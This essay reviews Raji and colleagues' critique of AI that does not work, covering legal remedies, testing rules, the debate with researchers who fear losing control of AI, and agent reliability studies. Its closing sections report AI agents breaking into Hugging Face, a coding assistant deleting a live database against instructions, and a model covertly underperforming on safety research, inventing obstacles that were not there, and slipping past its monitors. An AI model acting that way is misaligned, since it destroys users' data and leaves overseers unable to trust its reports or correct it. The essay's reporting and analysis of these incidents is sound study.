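Someone injured by a defective product can sue the maker or seller, even if another person bought it. That would suit many victims of AI failures. Raji and colleagues' 2022 statement that defective software had "never led to a products liability verdict" was too strong, at least for software inside machines. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a fatal crash after an expert blamed the car's throttle software.

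Courts had doubted whether software sold on its own was a "product", and had tended to treat lost money or lost work as a matter for contract law. Raji and colleagues cite a deeper difficulty identified by the legal scholar Bryan Choi. Because nobody can guarantee that complex software is free of bugs, a court can't easily decide how much testing would have been enough. Choi suggests borrowing from the law on car crashes, where courts accept that crashes will happen and ask how much the car's design added to the injury.

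Raji and colleagues reply that the failures they describe are more basic than an obscure bug. They point to the "malfunction doctrine", which lets a court infer a defect from circumstantial evidence when a product "fails to perform its manifestly intended function". A plaintiff might not have to find the fault inside a model that even its makers struggle to explain. But the doctrine fits a car whose brakes fail better than it fits a statistical tool. Even a good sepsis model misses some patients, so one missed case doesn't show that the model is defective. The plaintiff would need figures for many patients, which the hospital or vendor usually holds.

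Courts have since become more willing to treat software as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with the company's chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her products liability claims go forward where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. The case weakens the objection that software isn't a product, but it didn't test the malfunction doctrine, because the mother complained largely that the company had designed the app to draw children in.

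In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance software and ordered the company to pay about $243 million. Raji and colleagues had expected legal claims over software to be less difficult when it was part of a physical product such as a car.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage, a rule that resembles the American doctrine. But the directive covers only injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or data. A person who lost only welfare payments because of a faulty formula could not use it.

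### Contracts, discrimination and due process

Buyers have remedies of their own. US law reads promises called implied warranties into a sale of goods. The goods must be fit for their ordinary purpose, and for any particular purpose for which the seller knows the buyer is relying on its judgment. Raji and colleagues say AI that doesn't work breaches both warranties, but compensation is roughly limited to the price. They don't mention that software sellers commonly disclaim these warranties in the contract. Fraud can bring larger damages and even criminal charges, but it requires proof that the seller knowingly or intentionally misled the buyer. Raji and colleagues concede that none of their examples clearly shows this.

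"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" also argues that discrimination cases are easier to win when a tool doesn't work. Under US disparate impact doctrine, an employer may be liable for a test that screens out one group more than another, even if it didn't intend to discriminate. The employer can defend the test by showing that it is job-related. That defense fails if the tool measures the wrong thing, so evidence of poor construct validity would help the applicant.

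"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" overstates this advantage by suggesting that a tool's validity comes up before discrimination does. In an employment case, the applicant normally has to show the unequal effect first. A typical applicant rejected by a hiring tool that chose people at random could not show one, even though the tool would be useless. Federal help has also shrunk since an April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, although private lawsuits remain possible.

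Due process claims have done more for the people in the paper's examples. Governments must not take away benefits arbitrarily, and they can't easily justify a decision that rests on a faulty calculation. The Michigan claimants won the right to seek damages over MiDAS by arguing that the state had denied them due process. People can bring these claims against government agencies, which are largely outside the FTC's powers, but the Michigan claimants waited almost nine years from their first lawsuit for final approval of a settlement.

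### Testing before use

Most of these remedies apply after someone has been hurt or misled. Four months after the paper appeared, the White House published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, whose first principle was "safe and effective systems". It called for testing systems before deployment and said that some should not be deployed as a result. This was close to what Raji and colleagues wanted, but the document was not legally binding.

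An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office required federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it. It gave them a year to adopt this and other safeguards or stop using any system that lacked them. High-impact AI includes systems whose output is a main basis for decisions about people's rights or access to services. Agencies can grant themselves waivers, and the memorandum does not cover state systems such as MiDAS.

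The EU's AI Act goes further by covering private companies. A high-risk system, such as one for choosing job applicants, must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently, and its instructions must state how accurate it is. The law sets no general minimum, so what counts as appropriate depends largely on technical standards and regulators' judgment. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover.

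Any such rule depends on agencies and companies acknowledging that they have a system it covers. California requires an inventory of the high-risk automated systems its state agencies use. The state reported none in 2025 and six in 2026. The increase may reflect a change in what agencies chose to report as much as a change in what they used.

### Checks by makers and buyers

Raji and colleagues also recommend methods that organizations can adopt without waiting for the law. They borrow failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis from aerospace, where engineers write down how each part of a system could fail, what would follow and how anyone would notice. For a benefits formula, one entry might be a missing medical record, which could lead to a wrongful cut that nobody would notice unless the recipient appealed. Designers who wrote that entry would see that they needed a working appeals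 process before launch.

"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" doubts that such audits are enough. A company that audits itself has a conflict of interest. An outside consultancy may bring a fresher view, but companies rarely publish the results, and no general rule required them to in 2022. The paper calls self-regulation "far from adequate" and expects companies to make more effort where regulation exists. It also suggests that companies have a commercial reason to find failures. That depends on who notices the mistakes. A shop soon learns that its stock forecasts are wrong, but an employer never sees how well the people it rejected would have done the job.

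Other industries already have standards for functional safety, which means preventing harm from systems that don't work properly. Raji and colleagues suggest ISO 26262, which covers electronics in cars, and its counterparts in aviation and defense as templates. In aviation, companies agreed on many standards with little government involvement. Such standards would be harder to adapt to a hiring tool, because employers may disagree about what makes a good worker, whereas engineers can usually specify what a brake should do.

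Buyers can act sooner by writing performance requirements into their contracts. This could matter most for governments, which bought or commissioned several of the paper's worst examples. Idaho could have insisted on the right to disclose its Medicaid formula, and the UK Home Office could have asked for a trial of the voice software before canceling any visas. The US government has since used its buying power over AI differently, through an executive order that, according to Arnold & Porter, bars federal agencies from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas".

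## The dispute with researchers who fear capable AI

Some researchers fear that AI systems will become so capable that people can no longer stop or correct them. Raji and colleagues devote one paragraph to this fear and call it "extremely premature". They argue that anyone who worries that AI will work too well must first suppose "that it works at all". Far more evidence on this is available in December 2026 than in 2022, and it doesn't all favor one side.

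### Must AI work before it can be dangerous?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reports that hardly any scholarly publications systematically argue against the fear that AI could destroy humanity. Raji and colleagues also make their case only briefly, but it seems to have three steps. People can lose control of a system only if it is good at pursuing goals. The AI industry can't yet get its systems to carry out even clearly stated objectives. So the danger is remote, and deserves less attention than harms that are already happening.

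The first step is right if "works" means "is capable", since a program that can't plan or use a computer will not escape anyone's control. But the second step is about whether systems do what their makers ask, and a very capable system could still be bad at following instructions. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, worry about such systems.

Raji and colleagues describe these researchers as assuming that the main challenge is "to choose and design an appropriate goal", but that is only part of what worries them. Eight months earlier, Samuel Bowman, a computer scientist at New York University, had summarized their concerns in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021). One was that people would give a powerful system the wrong objective. Another was that the system would learn a slightly wrong version of the right one, which could be catastrophic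 even if the intended objective was safe. If the industry can't get systems to carry out declared objectives, there is more reason to take the second concern seriously.

"Works" can also mean "is reliable". An AI agent, which acts on a user's behalf, may complete most of its tasks but fail unpredictably on the rest. Such an agent might be too unreliable to trust with a bank account and still be capable enough to do serious harm.

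The last step of the argument depends on how fast AI improves and how long precautions take. Raji and colleagues write that it is "not controversial" to call the danger far from being realized. Bowman cited expert forecasts that highly capable AI could arrive within a few decades. Both statements could be true, since a few decades is perhaps a short time to invent safety methods and pass laws, even if it is a long time in the life of a product. The failures of MiDAS and similar systems are weak evidence of how fast AI will improve, because those systems have almost nothing in common with the ones that worry alignment researchers.

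The argument is more persuasive as a claim about priorities, since people wrongly accused of fraud needed regulators' attention in 2022. But that claim assumes that attention to one problem comes at the other's expense, and the two camps disagree about whether it does, according to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*. They suggest that the dispute stems partly from different views of how likely AI is to get out of control. They also find that the camps agree on a lot, including many of the same policies.

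### Underclaiming

Bowman's paper came before the one by Raji and colleagues, so he wasn't replying to them. He thanks Raji among the people whose conversation helped him develop his ideas. He wrote about natural language processing, the study of programs that handle human language, and complained that researchers embarrassed by hype had overcorrected. He called it "underclaiming" when they implied that the best systems were much less capable than those systems really were.

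His first example was a reading test. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang altered the test's passages in ways that fooled programs but not people. The best program they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the original test and 39 on the harder of two altered versions. By 2019 a newer program, XLNet, scored 89 and 69, which cut the errors on the altered version by about half. Yet researchers went on citing the 2017 result as if it described current systems. (The weakness hadn't gone away, since XLNet still lost 20 points to alterations that people could see through.)

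Bowman also took a random sample of ten papers from a 2021 conference that analyzed language models. None studied a model newer than summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, which Google had released in 2018. Newer models could perform much better. On one small test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa got 96% right. Ten papers is a small sample, and Bowman accepts that good analysis takes time. When he repeated the exercise on a later conference, the typical delay in studying new models had fallen from nearly three years to two.

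Some tests consist entirely of questions that a particular model has already got wrong. That model will score zero however good it is, so its score doesn't measure how often it fails in general. Similarly, the 283 incidents behind the 2022 classification can't be used to estimate how often AI systems fail in general.

Bowman proposed that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it. Most of the cases in "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" don't need the comparison with the best available model. Better software elsewhere didn't help the people MiDAS falsely accused, for example. But in the paragraph on losing control, Raji and colleagues move from products on sale to what the whole industry can do. Bad products are poor evidence about that, so this is where the paper comes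 closest to underclaiming.

Bowman thought underclaiming also made present harms harder to prevent. A researcher worried about bias might tell a company that the language model it uses to screen résumés doesn't understand language. If the company finds the model useful, it will stop trusting the researcher and may then ignore an accurate warning that the model is biased. Bowman wrote that models are often both useful and harmful, especially when the people running them aren't the ones they harm.

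This is a good objection to opening a critique with "it doesn't work" when the operator can see that the system does. It applies less well to many of the systems Raji and colleagues discuss, because operators such as employers screening applicants can't easily tell whether the systems work. Advising an employer to test the product still makes sense, as long as the critic is prepared for it to pass.

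### Raji's other writing on risk

Raji had engaged with safety research more closely in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), a short workshop paper written with Roel Dobbe when both were at the AI Now Institute in New York. It cites nothing later than 2020, so they probably wrote it before the 2022 paper. They took three problems from a well-known 2016 list by Dario Amodei and colleagues and compared each with real cases.

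One problem was safe exploration, which means letting a system learn by trial and error without doing damage. Raji and Dobbe illustrated it with two fatal crashes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida in 2016. Uber's software failed to identify the pedestrian, but the company was testing the car on public roads and had to expect failures. The operator in the car, who was supposed to take over, was looking at a phone. Managers could review operators' behavior afterward but rarely did. US crash investigators blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". In the Tesla case, they named the driver's overreliance on automation among the main causes.

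Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when checking its work is too expensive to do often. Their example was IBM's Watson, which drew its cancer advice from guidelines and journals. Doctors changed how they tested lung tumors after a new drug won approval on results from only 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, but four cases would not be enough to change Watson's recommendations.

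Raji and Dobbe conclude that investigators "hardly ever" blame such accidents on a technological malfunction alone, and that the people and organizations around the system matter as much. Three problems and a few hand-picked cases are too little evidence for "hardly ever". The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the 2022 paper, which set institutional failures aside to classify faults in the product. Still, the Uber case is useful to people who fear losing control of AI, because many of their plans rely on an attentive human supervisor.

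In October 2023, after attending a US Senate forum on AI alongside the heads of large technology companies, Raji published the essay *AI's Present Matters More Than Its Imagined Future* in The Atlantic. Its title is a claim about priorities, which could be right even if the imagined future is a real possibility.

Other critics no longer base their arguments on whether AI works. In an interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and longtime critic of talk about existential risk, accused AI companies of "a ploy for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape the rules in their own favor. She said they should be liable under existing law. That argument would apply even if their products worked perfectly.

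### Attempts to join the two concerns

Three months after Raji and colleagues published their paper, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued that the harms of existing AI could make other threats to humanity worse. On this view, those harms are relevant to existential risk even before anyone builds a superhuman machine. The paper offers possible mechanisms but no estimate of how likely they are.

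Government-backed reports also brought the subjects together. In May 2024 an international panel of experts published an interim report on the safety of advanced AI, which reprinted Raji and colleagues' classification of failures in a section on products that don't work as intended. The full report, with contributions from 96 experts, followed in January 2025 and grouped reliability problems, bias and loss of control under "risks from malfunctions". Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, again classed reliability problems and loss of control as malfunctions. It warned that agents are riskier because people have less chance to step in before a mistake does harm.

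Some incidents are both product failures and cases of an AI system taking destructive action against instructions. In 2025, for example, a coding assistant from Replit deleted a customer's live database despite being told not to.

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Dobbe, by then at Delft University of Technology, objected to the 2025 report's approach. He argues that reliability is related to safety but isn't the same thing. He draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of the whole system of machines, people and organizations. A benefits formula could work exactly as its designers specified every time and still deprive people of care they need. A tool that often fails can also be safe if a competent person checks everything it produces.

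The same distinction matters for loss of control. Making a system more reliable removes one kind of danger if the system has the right aims, but makes it better at pursuing the wrong ones if it doesn't. Classifying both unreliability and loss of control as "malfunctions" could hide this from a policymaker who assumes that progress on one is progress on the other.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, tried to show that safety research was already broader than its reputation suggested. They found 2,783 candidate papers by searching two academic databases and following up citations from 11 influential papers, and kept 383. They sorted these into eight groups. The largest dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest, on undesirable behavior, included the few papers that discussed existential risk directly. They conclude that AI safety continues the older tradition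 of making technology safe, and that linking it too closely with extinction puts off people who could contribute.

Their method partly determined this result. They searched for AI papers containing forms of "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is a common word in papers about noisy data. As they acknowledge, they also mostly left out unreviewed papers and online forums, where much of the work on existential risk appears. Their search, which ended in November 2023, shows that many people work on making ordinary systems dependable, but it doesn't show how the field as a whole divides its effort.

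### Measuring reliability

Narayanan and Kapoor, the critics of AI "snake oil", helped to produce the most detailed test of whether more capable agents are also more dependable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) first circulated in February and was later extended to models released by the middle of the year. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the oldest from early 2024.

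The models attempted 165 research and reasoning tasks from a benchmark called GAIA, and 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks from another called τ-bench. Earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each model tried every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some of the software tools fail, and they asked each agent how confident it was in its work.

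They scored reliability as the average of three things:

- **consistency**, whether repeated attempts turn out alike
- **robustness**, whether performance survives changes in wording or conditions
- **predictability**, whether the agent's confidence matches its results

They reported safety separately, measuring how often and how badly an agent broke rules, so that a good average could not hide a rare disaster.

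Over 24 months of rapid gains in capability, overall reliability improved only a little. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the request. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Safety improved, with the newest leading models breaking far fewer rules, and their stated confidence had become more accurate on average.

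Rabanser and colleagues' measure of consistency may make progress look slower than it would seem to users. For each task, they take the share of successful attempts, *p*, and calculate (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds on all five attempts, or fails on all five, scores 1, while one that succeeds on four scores 0.36. So if a new model succeeds four times out of five at a task its predecessor always failed, the score for that task falls from 1 to 0.36. The researchers designed the measure this way to separate reliability from ability, but most customers would prefer the new model. Most models also already handled tool failures and format changes well, which left little room for improvement on those measures.

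Even so, agents are inconsistent, and this matters most where nobody checks their work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when acting alone. This supports Raji and colleagues' insistence on testing products before relying on them, but not their dismissal of the fear of losing control. Rabanser and colleagues did not examine whether agents share their users' aims, and they warn that an agent could be consistent, robust and well calibrated "while still pursuing goals misaligned with user intent".

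### Capability and misbehavior in 2026

The events of 2026 make it much harder to argue that the warning signs of an AI catastrophe have not appeared, as a skeptic still could in December 2025. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) cited the absence of two such signs, self-improving AI and "strategic misalignment", as a reason to doubt that catastrophe was near.

The best AI systems now work on at least some tasks. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. After several independent checks, the Lean community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean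 verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

This success is compatible with the poor consistency that Rabanser and colleagues measured in agents. False starts do little harm in mathematics when a computer can reject any invalid step. But in Michigan, accusations against benefit claimants took effect whether or not they were correct. An unreliable system can therefore do extraordinary work where its output is easy to check and still be unfit for decisions about people.

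Unreliability is also less reassuring about dangerous behavior than it might seem, because an intruder can fail many times and needs to succeed only once. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, published its investigation of AI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. (Inconsistency might still help people keep control over a longer period, if a system had to deceive them again and again and sometimes slipped.)

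On November 4, 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. The company tested it on matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items under the first description and about 16% under the second. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap.

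The model completed over a third fewer items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, but most items went unfinished either way, so the description accounts for only a small part of the failure. OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and said that openly refusing many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, would arguably have been right. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behavior, but the company didn't find the exact cause.

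None of the ten types of failure from 2022 is a good description of a system that can do a task better than it does and conceals the difference. One could call this behavior a design failure, since something in training produced it, or a robustness issue, since performance changed with the setting. The communication failures look closer, but in those a seller misleads a customer about a product, whereas here the system itself misrepresented its work.

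Raji and colleagues built their list from incidents up to 2021, so that gap is understandable. Raji and Dobbe had argued that researchers should keep revising their ideas of safety against real cases, and by that standard, what OpenAI's staff saw justifies adding a new type to the list. It also complicates the remedy of testing before use. A buyer who tested GPT-6 Astra only on capability research could have overestimated what it would do for a safety team, and OpenAI reported that its own monitors mostly missed the behavior. The company measured the difference by comparing the model's work on matched tasks described in two ways, much as an auditor might send an employer matching résumés under different names.
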